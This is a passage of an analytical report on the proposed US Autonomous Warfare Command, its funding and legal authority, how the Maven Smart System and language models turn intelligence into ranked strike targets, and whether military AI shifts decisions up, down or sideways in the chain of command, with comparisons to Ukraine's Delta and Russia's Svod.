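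### The money, the defence bill and the memo of 30 November

Ernst put the group's budget at $225 million in fiscal year 2026 and the request for 2027 at about $55 billion, which Hegseth said would help launch the new command. The administration wanted to raise most of this money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the reconciliation bill might not pass. Senate appropriators then offered the group $3 billion in the regular spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, which is far more than its 2026 budget but about a twentieth of the request.

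The midterm elections made the larger sum less likely. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, forecast that Democrats would take both chambers by wide margins in January, and they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. The House and Senate had still not agreed on the defence policy bill, which Senator Tim Kaine expected to "get resolved at the same time" as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The government would run out of money on 11 December, and Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* noted how few working days were left. If Congress only extends existing funding for a year, the command will have another problem, because such extensions usually forbid new programmes.

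Project Agincourt is going ahead regardless. On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior officials and combatant commanders a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026) published two days later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They told the department to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. They added that if Congress does not legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

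Title 10 already lets the President establish combatant commands through the Secretary, and Section 917 refers to that power. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law, which is true of the most ambitious version. Only Congress can provide new money and any purchasing or personnel powers that the Secretary does not already hold and so cannot delegate.

Delegation would leave the executive's control intact, since Hegseth or a successor could take the powers back. The command would be weaker than under section 917, but Congress would be worse off because there would be no $20 million ceiling, separate budget category, annual reports or statutory limit on commanding forces in other regions. Lawmakers who reject the section because they distrust the new command could therefore end up with a version of it they know less about.

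Congress would still have some influence over the command, because it can refuse the money and the Senate must approve any four-star appointment. If the Pentagon keeps to its timetable, the nomination will reach the Senate after Democrats have taken control. Senators could then ask Hegseth to accept some of the missing limits before they confirm the commander.

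## How an AI command system turns data into orders

The new Autonomous Warfare Command would buy both drones and software for giving orders. Much of the US military already shares one such software product, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Department of Defense. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which unit should strike them. A user can then order the strike from the same screen. People make some of the decisions along the way, and others follow from how someone configured the software beforehand.

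### What Maven is and who uses it

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped develop software that recognised objects in the footage, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir replaced it and has been the main contractor since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and now covers planning and command as well as image analysis.

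Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. It had 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Ten of the eleven combatant commands had the software by April 2025, according to *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse, 2025), by three members of European Command's staff. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Maven has reached every command. If so, the last one got it within the following year.

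Maven belongs to a wider effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services and of allies. If an Army radar detects a missile that only a Navy ship can shoot down, the ship should receive the radar's data directly instead of through a series of telephone calls. The Pentagon has worked on this since 2019. CSIS reports that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

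On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of this effort, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). He gave the department until the end of September to make Maven a program of record, meaning an approved programme with its own line in the defence budget. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. In August an official said only that it was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

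A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the new status could change Maven's purpose. The official sees a fundamental difference between software that shows commanders what is happening and software they use to command.

NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. American and allied officers can therefore use similar software, but the governments in NATO's council have to agree on the rules for using force. The German or Turkish government may object to a software setting that the US government accepts.

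### One target, from satellite to strike

The table shows how a system like Maven might handle a hypothetical case in which a satellite photographs a lorry carrying a ballistic missile in a wooded valley. CSIS describes what Maven's users see and do but not what the software stores, so the last column lists records that such a system could keep.

| Step | Input | Output | What the software works out | Who can change the result | Possible record |
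|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals, reports | Data with a time and place | How to sort and format it | Intelligence staff who direct the sensors | The original data |
| Fusion | All of those feeds, plus maps and databases | One shared map | Whether several reports concern the same object | An analyst who separates or joins them | The sources behind each symbol |
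| Detection | Images | A labelled object with a confidence score | Whether the object looks like a missile launcher | An analyst who confirms or rejects the label | The score, the model's version and the analyst's verdict |
| Ranking | Confirmed objects and the commander's priorities | An ordered list | Each target's place on the list | Targeting staff and the commander | The scores and the formula |
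| Matching to a weapon | The target, and the position, fuel and weapons of nearby units | Ranked options for a strike | Which option comes first | The officer who matches weapons to targets | The options and the choice |
| Legal and command review | The target file, an estimate of civilian harm, the no-strike list | Approval, refusal or conditions | Possibly a summary or a check against rules | The commander, on a lawyer's advice | Names, times and any written reasons |
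| Tasking | The approved strike | An order to a unit | How to fill in and route the order | The commander, who can cancel it, and the crew, who can hold fire | The order and the unit's reply |
| Assessment | Images and reports from after the strike | A damage estimate, and possibly a new target list | Whether the target looks destroyed | An analyst, and the commander who decides whether to strike again | Before-and-after images |

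The early steps save the most labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources. To fuse them, the software has to recognise when a radar return, a radio call and a shape in a photograph come from the same lorry. If it wrongly merges two vehicles, every later step uses the mistaken result, and an analyst may not notice because the map shows a single symbol.

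When the software detects the lorry, it draws a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware. Users can then list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The ranking matters because the lorry may drive away in twenty minutes. If it is four-hundredth on the list, probably nobody will look at it in time, even though nobody has decided to spare it.

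To choose a weapon, the software compares the available units by distance, fuel and time to reach the target. The review, by contrast, depends on judgement. Quinn and his colleagues list the conditions a strike normally has to meet: someone has confirmed that the military still knows where the target is, the expected collateral damage is within acceptable limits, the lawyers have approved, and a suitable aircraft and munition are available. Software can easily check whether an aircraft is available, but it can check whether the collateral damage is acceptable only if someone has already set the limit.

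In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the same user who selected the target can order the strike and watch the result. A planned campaign involves more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the plans staff turn the target database into a war plan, and the operations staff use it to write air tasking orders, which tell units what to attack. This gives more people a chance to object, though each may assume somebody else has checked the target.

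According to Klare, the system can review damage reports after the strike and produce new target lists within minutes. If it wrongly assesses that the launcher survived, it could put that location back on the list just as rescuers arrive.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its evidence for faster targeting is fairly good, but it gives no error rates from before and after Maven, so the claim about judgement remains unproven.

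### Detection models, language models and agents

Three kinds of AI do different parts of this work. A detection model is trained on labelled images to recognise particular objects, and produces a label and a score. Testers can show it thousands of photographs of lorries and launchers and count its mistakes, but the test is informative only if the photographs resemble the images the model will process in the war.

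A language model produces text in answer to almost any request. In Maven it can summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action, and officers can question it about what the detection models have found. An officer might ask whether the launcher's recent movements suggest that it is about to fire. There may be no agreed right answer to compare with the reply, which makes testing harder. Language models also change often, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that testing them once before deployment no longer works.

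An agent uses a language model to carry out several steps, using other software where needed. Quinn and his colleagues proposed that once a commander has approved a course of action, agents could issue short follow-on orders, update maps, assign tasks to subordinate units and adjust supply plans. If the commander approves the attack on the launcher, an agent might order a tanker aircraft to a new position and tell a ground unit to stay clear.

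Staff officers proposed this in 2025, and their proposal isn't evidence that agents issue such orders today. But it could change what approval means, because a commander who signs a plan may also be approving a dozen later orders that nobody has written yet.

Maven users can build some of these tools themselves. CSIS mentions a feature called Maven Logic, which lets people who can't write code create functions that run on language models. An officer could make a useful tool in an afternoon, and other officers might rely on it before anyone outside the headquarters knew it existed.

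### Maven and Claude in Operation Epic Fury

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran that President Trump had authorised and US Central Command ran. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure covers the campaign's targets as a whole and does not show how many the software found first, or how many had been in military databases for years.

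Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He did not name the tools. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop.

The Pentagon also released some usage figures. At the peak, users went through about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use produced in the Iran campaign. The figures are consistent with language models helping to plan strikes, but also with staff officers using them to summarise thousands of routine reports.

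The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site. The Post's sources were three people familiar with the system, according to an extract on OODA Loop. The Decoder also cites a Guardian report that Maven recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If the claim about legal assessment is true, software is now involved in the step that most depends on a lawyer's judgement, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for it.

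Defense One argues that such reports overstate Claude's role. Maven could fuse data and assess damage before it included any language model. By Defense One's account, Claude helps coordinate the other modules and makes them easier to use, but does not itself recommend targets.

The two versions may be more similar than they seem. If an officer asks for the ten most important air-defence sites and Claude passes the request to a separate ranking module, Claude still turns the word "important" into search terms. Different terms could produce a different list, even though Claude does not choose the targets itself.

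Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a republished Reuters story. The company has commercial and legal reasons to say this, but its statement matches Cooper's on who makes the final decision. Neither statement explains how a target comes to be shown to the person who approves it.

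Even the language model used in the Iran campaign is unclear. *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* (IBTimes UK) reports that a senior military official credited the chatbot Grok with a role, and its headline refers to the first 96 hours. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) attributes 2,000 targets in the same period to Maven, whose language features have so far come from Anthropic, according to CSIS. The military may have used Grok and Anthropic's model, Claude, for different jobs. The Pentagon has since moved to drop Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use.

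### Settings that carry policy

A military headquarters has to configure an AI command system before anyone can use it, and some settings involve choices about whom to attack and at what risk.

- **Data included.** The software can take account of a hospital only if someone has loaded its location. Out-of-date intelligence reportedly led to the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war.
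- **Confidence thresholds.** Suppose an area contains 50 launchers among 1,000 vehicles. With a high threshold, a model might mark 30 launchers and 5 ordinary lorries. With a lower one, it might mark 45 launchers and 80 lorries. The lower threshold protects the enemy's intended victims better but puts more lorry drivers in danger.
- **Target categories.** Central Command's published list for the first day included "military communication networks", according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reveals Details of 'Operation Epic Fury' Targeting Iranian Military Sites*. Someone has to decide whether a telephone exchange that both soldiers and civilians use belongs in that category.
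- **Ranking weights.** These determine how much each consideration counts when the software orders the list.
- **Expected-harm limits.** A limit can remove a target from the list or send the decision to a more senior person.
- **Access rights.** These determine who can see a target, change its entry or approve a strike. On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access to Maven from selected commands to all of them, including the reserves, as Terrill reports.

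The choice of language model can also affect what the system recommends. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. A new model may summarise the same reports with more emphasis on the threat and less on the doubts, even if all other settings stay the same.

Ranking weights are the easiest of these settings to show with numbers. Suppose a commander has ordered his staff to destroy the enemy's missiles, air defences and command posts while keeping civilian harm low. He has aircraft for one strike tonight. The software gives each target a mark out of ten for military value, urgency and risk to civilians, and combines them as follows:

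score = 3 × value + 2 × urgency − w × risk

The staff can set w, the weight on civilian risk, to any number they like.

| Target | Value | Urgency | Risk | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile launcher at the edge of a village | 8 | 9 | 6 | **36** | 24 |
| Radar on an empty hilltop | 7 | 4 | 1 | 28 | **26** |
| Command bunker in a city | 10 | 4 | 8 | 30 | 14 |

The software recommends the launcher by a wide margin when the weight w is 1, and switches to the radar when w passes 2.6. The commander's order is the same throughout, and either recommendation is a reasonable way to carry it out.

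The lower weight may be right. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded city, sparing the village could lead to many more deaths elsewhere. But civilian leaders might want to make this kind of judgement themselves, or at least know about it.

Unlike a weight, a limit removes targets from the list altogether. If the staff tell the software to exclude every target with a risk above 5, only the radar remains, whatever the value of w. If they raise the limit to 7, the launcher is included again and, with w at 1, ranks first. Civilians who approve a limit therefore still leave much of the ranking to whoever sets the weights.

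Staff officers made such trade-offs long before they had software, usually in their heads and often inconsistently. If a weight is written down, someone can read it, question it and test how another number would change the list. In principle, an AI command system could therefore give civilians a better view of military judgement than they have ever had. It cannot do so if the ranking comes from a language model simply told to put the most important targets first, because the instruction then replaces the weight and there is no number to examine.

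CSIS mentions an algorithm that ranks the aircraft and other units available for a strike, but does not explain its formula. It also gives no confidence threshold or harm limit for Maven, although it had seen some of Palantir's unpublished documentation. The Pentagon has good reason to keep the exact values secret in wartime, because an enemy who knew the values could park launchers where the software would rank them low.

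### Who chooses the settings

Several groups influence the settings. The President and the Secretary of Defense choose the aims of a campaign and can restrict what the military may attack. In the process Defense One describes, intelligence staff build the target database and the no-strike lists. The combatant commander has legal authority over planning in his region, so his staff probably turn his priorities into categories and weights.

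At European Command, contractors from the consulting firm Booz Allen also connect data sources and build AI tools inside Maven. An engineer who builds a ranking tool must set a starting value for each weight, and a busy staff may never change those values.

Civilians do oversee Maven as a programme. Feinberg moved responsibility for it to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Stanley heads, and an Army colonel directs the work there. Feinberg's memo also promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for the system's performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). These officials can find out whether the detection models work and what the software costs. But Stanley said his office develops algorithms and sends them to operational users, who then "reconstruct" the process. He may therefore not know how a particular headquarters has set up its rankings during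 a war.

This is even harder to tell from outside the chain of command. In their reported remarks on Maven in Iran, Stanley, Mazol and Cooper did not say who had set the weights and limits or whether any civilian had reviewed them. When DefenseScoop asked how the transfer of responsibility for Maven would work, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. President Trump called for reliable and controllable systems in his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to ensure this.

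The Pentagon has also classified the goals of the operation, according to an inspector general's report described in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026). Even if the ranking weights were public, people could not judge whether they suited the purpose of the war.

Civilian leaders have controlled at least one such setting before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The rule evidently did not restrain him much, but it made him personally responsible for each strike because commanders had to request it from his office. Setting a ranking weight requires no such request, so if a major sets it to 1 and the launcher by the village appears at the top of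 the list, the Secretary has no particular reason to ask why.

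## Whether AI moves decisions up or down the chain

Rumsfeld's rule sent some decisions up to a civilian, but a major can end up making similar ones when they depend on a ranking weight. Some people expect AI to move more decisions up the chain, because a general or a president can now watch and direct a small unit. Others expect decisions to move down, because a captain can get analysis that only a headquarters used to have. Authority could also move sideways to the engineers and staff officers who configure the software, who may be outside the chain of command.

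### Senior leaders who direct small units

A senior leader who wanted to direct a small unit used to need a large staff and a lot of time to find out what the unit was facing and work out what it should do. An AI command system can show a platoon's position and drone video on a screen thousands of miles away and draft an order in seconds, so a defence secretary could, in principle, tell the platoon which house to search.

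President Lyndon Johnson did something similar with much less technology. During Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, he chose many of the targets himself, often at Tuesday lunches with the Secretaries of Defense and State and his national security adviser. No military officer attended regularly until late 1967. Military commanders proposed targets, and civilian officials reviewed them before Johnson saw them. The group considered each target's military value, the danger to American pilots, the likely civilian deaths and the risk of drawing another country into the war. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American troops neared its border, and Johnson feared provoking it again.

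Many officers resented Johnson's selection of bombing targets, and in August 1967 a Senate subcommittee took their side. Johnson then released more targets. Some officers kept blaming the White House for the campaign's failure, though heavier bombing probably would not have worked while the Communist forces in the South needed so few supplies from outside. Even if Johnson chose badly, centralising target selection increased civilian direction of the war, because an elected president made choices that officers would otherwise have made.

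Johnson's control was also less complete than is often assumed. He decided on fixed targets such as bridges and power stations, but pilots on patrol chose most of the lorries, trains and boats they attacked, within zones that Washington had set. AI makes it easier to prepare targets for a president to review, but it does not give him more time to review them. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a president who spent one minute on each target would have needed nearly six hours a day.

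A decision may move up the chain of command without reaching a civilian. If a general at Central Command's headquarters in Florida starts directing platoons in the Middle East, captains lose authority to the general, but the Secretary of Defense gains none.

### Local units with a headquarters' analysis

Mission command is a doctrine in which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025), Sorin Matei and Kyle Reed argue that AI could strengthen it. Matei is a professor of communication at Purdue University, and Reed is an intelligence warrant officer in the US Army. They cite research on information overload suggesting that more information improves a decision up to a point and then makes it worse. They therefore think a unit should send a lot of detailed data up the chain and get short,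 clear guidance back.

One proposal is for AI to condense battlefield information for commanders in two steps. Software would first turn raw video, reports and signals into linked records of people, places and events. It would then search those records for answers to the few questions that the commander has marked as critical. Instead of forty reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander might read that his main supply route is cut and that he should switch to another within four hours. A short message is also more likely to get through when the enemy is jamming communications.

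This would save the battalion commander a lot of reading and let him act without waiting for analysis from his superiors' staff. It is less clear that he would gain authority. He gets a conclusion and a recommendation, while his superiors can see the whole picture and are better placed than ever to tell him which road to take. If he doubts the new route, he has to ask them or trust the software.

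Matei and Reed warn that so much visibility can tempt senior leaders to micromanage. They recommend careful design and training but propose no limit on what a senior officer may order. They suggest measuring how much data arrives, how long the software takes to process it, how quickly a detection leads to action, and how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations. All four measures could improve in an army where colonels make the captains' decisions, so they would not reveal the problem. Matei and Reed also cite a simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, but this result does not show which level of command made the decisions.

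### Delta and Svod

Ukraine's Delta software offers better evidence, because soldiers use it every day in a war. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes a morning in a regiment's underground command post. The software marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on a map that every unit nearby could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were closing in. When the first one missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

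In this account the regiment went directly to its neighbours without asking a general for permission or help. A battalion chief of staff in another formation told the reporters that the time from the report of an enemy position to the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Officers can also click on a Russian howitzer and see when someone first spotted it, which units have attacked it and how often. A front-line unit would once have had to ask an intelligence section for that history, which might not have been recorded.

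Delta also makes it easier for senior commanders to direct those below them. Ukraine's defence minister, quoted by Janes, said that commanders at all levels use it. The regiment's commander said that he can open the map and "see who is where and doing what", and so can his superiors.

The map also does not determine who commands a drone. Both armies are still debating how independent drone units should relate to ground commanders, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). An infantry commander may want every drone over the trench in front of him, while the drone unit would rather attack fuel lorries fifteen kilometres behind that trench.

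Russia spent two decades trying to build a single automated system to link sensors, commanders and weapons at every level of its armed forces, much as the Pentagon's joint command-and-control project is meant to. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military has now shifted its effort to smaller programs for specific battlefield tasks. One of these, Svod, gives tactical commanders a shared map and helps them sort data and prioritise targets. NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, from a NATO-accredited centre that studies command, compares Svod's purpose with Delta's and describes Svod as a tactical tool rather than an overarching system.

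In this sense the Svod software is less centralised than some Western designs, but RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* describes an army whose command structure the Kremlin keeps centralised for political reasons, because it regards initiative at lower levels as a threat. Officers do well by complying and risk punishment if they act without permission. A Russian battery commander may therefore see a target sooner but still wait for orders from a superior.

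Some of Russia's new software also strengthens supervision from above. In 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a central database of drone strikes. CSIS reports that it links each pilot's video to a personal identification number, so instructors can track his performance and he cannot easily invent a hit. Commanders who have long received false reports have good reason to want such a database, which also lets them judge individual pilots from far away.

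It is too early to compare the two systems' results. Svod finished its trials in December 2025, and the first units were due to receive it in April 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*. There is more evidence about Glaz/Groza, an older Russian program. A drone operator marks a target, and a second soldier's tablet calculates how to aim the guns. CSIS says this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. Russian crews can evidently act faster on the targets they find, even though their superiors have given them little more freedom to decide what to do.

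### People who configure the software

Nobody has publicly identified the developer of Glaz/Groza. CSIS thinks it came from the volunteers and civilian engineers who support the Russian war effort. The army now teaches it at an artillery academy. The developer may never have held a military command, but their choices about what the operator can mark and what the gunner sees affect thousands of fire missions.

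People who configure software can also gain influence, though less obviously. A newer part of Groza lets units reserve radio frequencies so that their drones do not jam one another. Whoever sets the reservation rules can decide whose drones fly first when frequencies are scarce. In the process Matei and Reed describe, someone has to turn the commander's critical questions into conditions that trigger an alert. If an alert requires two damaged bridges, the commander may not learn that one has been damaged.

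Authority that moves sideways, to engineers and contractors, is weaker than authority that moves up or down the chain. An engineer cannot order an attack, and a commander who dislikes a setting can have it changed. But he can't do that if he doesn't know the setting exists, and he probably won't know if it looks technical but reflects a policy choice. Authority can also move sideways while it moves up or down, since a president and a captain may both be choosing from a list ranked by the same contractor's program.

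Governments can bring the people who configure the software under their own direction. Volunteers created Delta, but an army colonel now leads its development for the Ukrainian defence ministry. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* found in 2024 that the ministry was delivering improvements faster than the volunteers had, despite its bureaucracy.

### Decisions made in advance

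Sometimes leaders deliberately settle a decision beforehand. Pre-delegation is authority granted in advance for use when there is no time or no means to ask. A leader can make a decision personally only if

time available ≥ time to identify the threat + time to reach the leader + time to decide + time to send the order

Suppose these steps take two, three, four and one minutes, for a total of ten. A missile flying just above the sea at nearly the speed of sound may appear on a warship's radar about 30 kilometres away and hit the ship in under two minutes. That is too little time to consult a defence secretary, so the captain acts under standing rules, and the crew can set the ship's last-ditch guns to fire automatically. A ballistic missile from Iran takes roughly 12 minutes to reach Israel, which is barely enough for these steps because the interceptor has to launch well before the missile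 lands. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves time for consultation. But the soldiers who operate the American interceptors still work under rules that senior leaders approved in advance, in case the soldiers cannot reach anyone in time.

President Dwight Eisenhower faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. He worried that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut his communications before he could respond. In 1957 he approved letting commanders use nuclear weapons in such an emergency, and by the end of 1959 selected senior commanders had detailed instructions. They could act if an attack left the President no time to decide or if they had no way to reach him. In air defence, for example, American fighters would have fired nuclear-armed rockets at incoming bombers.

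Eisenhower's instructions exercised civilian control, because an elected president decided who could act and in what circumstances. But in January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that under them a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left much of the arrangement in place, but in 1962 he ordered that nuclear weapons in Europe be fitted with locks that troops could not open without a code. The public saw Eisenhower's instructions only decades later, so voters had no chance to object to them.

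A president who pre-delegates authority cannot know the circumstances in which someone will use it. Eisenhower relied on a senior officer to judge whether an attack had begun. Software can take over part of this judgement by applying criteria that someone wrote years earlier. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. British investigators found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, when the battery needed to recognise only those that Iraq might have.

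AI could reduce the need for pre-delegation. In the example above, software that identified the threat in ten seconds would give a leader almost two more minutes to think. But commanders may prefer to use the time to fire sooner. The Ukrainian battalion went from 20 minutes to five because Russian guns move. Faster enemy software would also shorten the time available.

### The CSIS study of AI-assisted staffs

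The structure of a commander's staff also affects where decisions are made. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 CSIS study by Jensen and Strohmeyer, tries to compare several structures. It argues that American military staffs still have much the same functional sections as Napoleon's and are too slow for a war against China, and it proposes three replacements, each built around AI agents.

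The team gave three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, access to a library of more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history, and American and Chinese doctrine. It asked them to design new staffs based on the ideas of three sociologists and to list each staff's strengths and weaknesses. The models then assessed how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and an amphibious landing. Experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops of about ten people each. For a statistical comparison, the models also gave each design 90 scores, apparently out of five.

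| Design | How people and AI agents divide the work | Blockade | Strikes | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each section keeps a few experts, who check the work of their own agent | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 |
| Relational | Clusters of agents draft competing plans, and a commander or a few senior officers choose among them | 3.60 | 3.50 | **4.60** |
| Adaptive | A small staff and its agents continually revise the plan as events unfold | **4.07** | **4.40** | 4.23 |

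Jensen and Strohmeyer concluded that the Adaptive design was best. They give its overall average as 4.39, but its three scenario scores average 4.23, which is still the highest of the three designs. The averages they give for the other two designs are consistent with their scores. Jensen later wrote, in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, that the Adaptive design "outperformed alternatives in each case". This is true for each of the three AI models, but the Relational design scored highest in the landing scenario.

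The more serious problem is that the same language models helped invent the designs and then scored them. The differences in scores were statistically significant, but three models answered the same prompts many times, so this shows only that the models preferred one description fairly consistently. No staff of any design fought a simulated battle against an opponent. The models often assumed that communications would survive, which is one of the main uncertainties. They also did not score a conventional staff, so the results cannot support the paper's claim that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than traditional ones.

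The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used, and he and his co-author had already called for new staff structures in War on the Rocks that April. They do call the results illustrative, and their main recommendation is several years of experiments. Scale AI wants every major wargame that uses AI to include a comparison of staffs with and without agents. That would be a much better test, especially if someone who doesn't sell such products judged the results.

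The scores also measure only how well a staff might fight, not whether a defence secretary could get bad news from it or change its plan halfway through. Jensen and Strohmeyer come closest to this question when they discuss the start of a blockade. Citing the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban missile crisis, they suggest that the Relational design, which depends most on human judgement, could be safer while political leaders are still trying to avoid a war. They still prefer the Adaptive design overall because it is faster. A civilian leader might reasonably prefer the Relational design, since he most needs to hold the military back in the first days of a crisis.

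### Smaller staffs and missing objections

Jensen has good reasons for wanting smaller staffs. A large headquarters is slow to coordinate, and its radio emissions and vehicles make it easy to find. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly attacked Russian command posts in Ukraine. If AI agents draft the routine documents, fewer people have to work in a headquarters that the enemy is trying to hit.

But some of those people would have objected to a bad plan. A captain in the logistics section may know that a bridge cannot carry tank transporters, or an intelligence analyst may remember that an informant has lied before. The arithmetic is the same as for merged commands. If each officer independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw and speaking up, a staff of ten catches it about 65 percent of the time and a staff of three about 27 percent. Each of the three officers might be somewhat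 more likely to speak up, since they would spend less time making slides and might feel more responsible for the result.

Matei and Reed would keep the senior officers who advise on life-and-death decisions and cut the support personnel beneath them. This protects the most experienced advisers, but they often learn about problems from the personnel who would be cut. Officers also learn by planning. An officer who has spent two days trying to make a route work knows why it fails and can explain this when the commander suggests it again a week later. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that AI agents put this learning at risk.

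Their Relational design offers a partial substitute, because one cluster of agents can criticize another's plan. A commander could get more alternatives this way than any human staff has time to write. But if every cluster runs on the same language model, they may all overlook the same thing. Jensen and Strohmeyer also suggest that the commander could give the agents his own account of how he likes to fight, which would make them suit him better but probably challenge him less.

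Unlike an AI agent, an officer who thinks a plan is reckless can refuse to take part, which matters more when an order needs fewer people to carry it out. He can also report the plan to an inspector general or answer questions from a congressional committee years later. An agent's objection may survive in a log, but people outside the headquarters will learn of it only if someone keeps the log and lets them read it.

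### What favours each direction

Time and political risk explain much of the pattern. Leaders tend to take over a decision when they have hours to make it and a mistake could widen the war, as Johnson did with targets near China. The local unit usually keeps decisions that must be made in minutes, such as whether to strike a gun that will soon move. When there are only seconds, the response follows a rule written in advance, so whoever wrote the rule made the real choice.

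Good communications can move decisions up or down the chain, since the link that brings a captain better analysis also lets a general interrupt him. When the link fails, the captain has only the software and authority he already had. NATO C2COE warns that jamming could quickly reduce Svod's value if it depends on central servers or satellite connections. The link's owner also has some power, even if it is a private company outside the chain of command. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* reports that in February 2026 SpaceX cut off the unauthorised Starlink access on which Russian units had relied.

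Doctrine affects what people do with the same information. An American captain whose superiors believe in mission command may act on what he sees, while a Russian captain may wait for permission. But commanders can abandon doctrine under pressure. A general who has promised his subordinates freedom may find it hard not to intervene when live video shows one of them making a mistake.

Of these conditions, governments can change access rights most easily. If a battalion commander can open the reports behind a recommendation, he can check it himself and has less need to defer to his superiors. Likewise, a defence secretary has a way to question the general in charge of Central Command if the secretary's civilian staff can see the command's map and the options its officers rejected. Without that access, the secretary will still depend on what the general tells him, even if the general knows far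 more about each platoon than he used to.

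## When human approval is more than a formality

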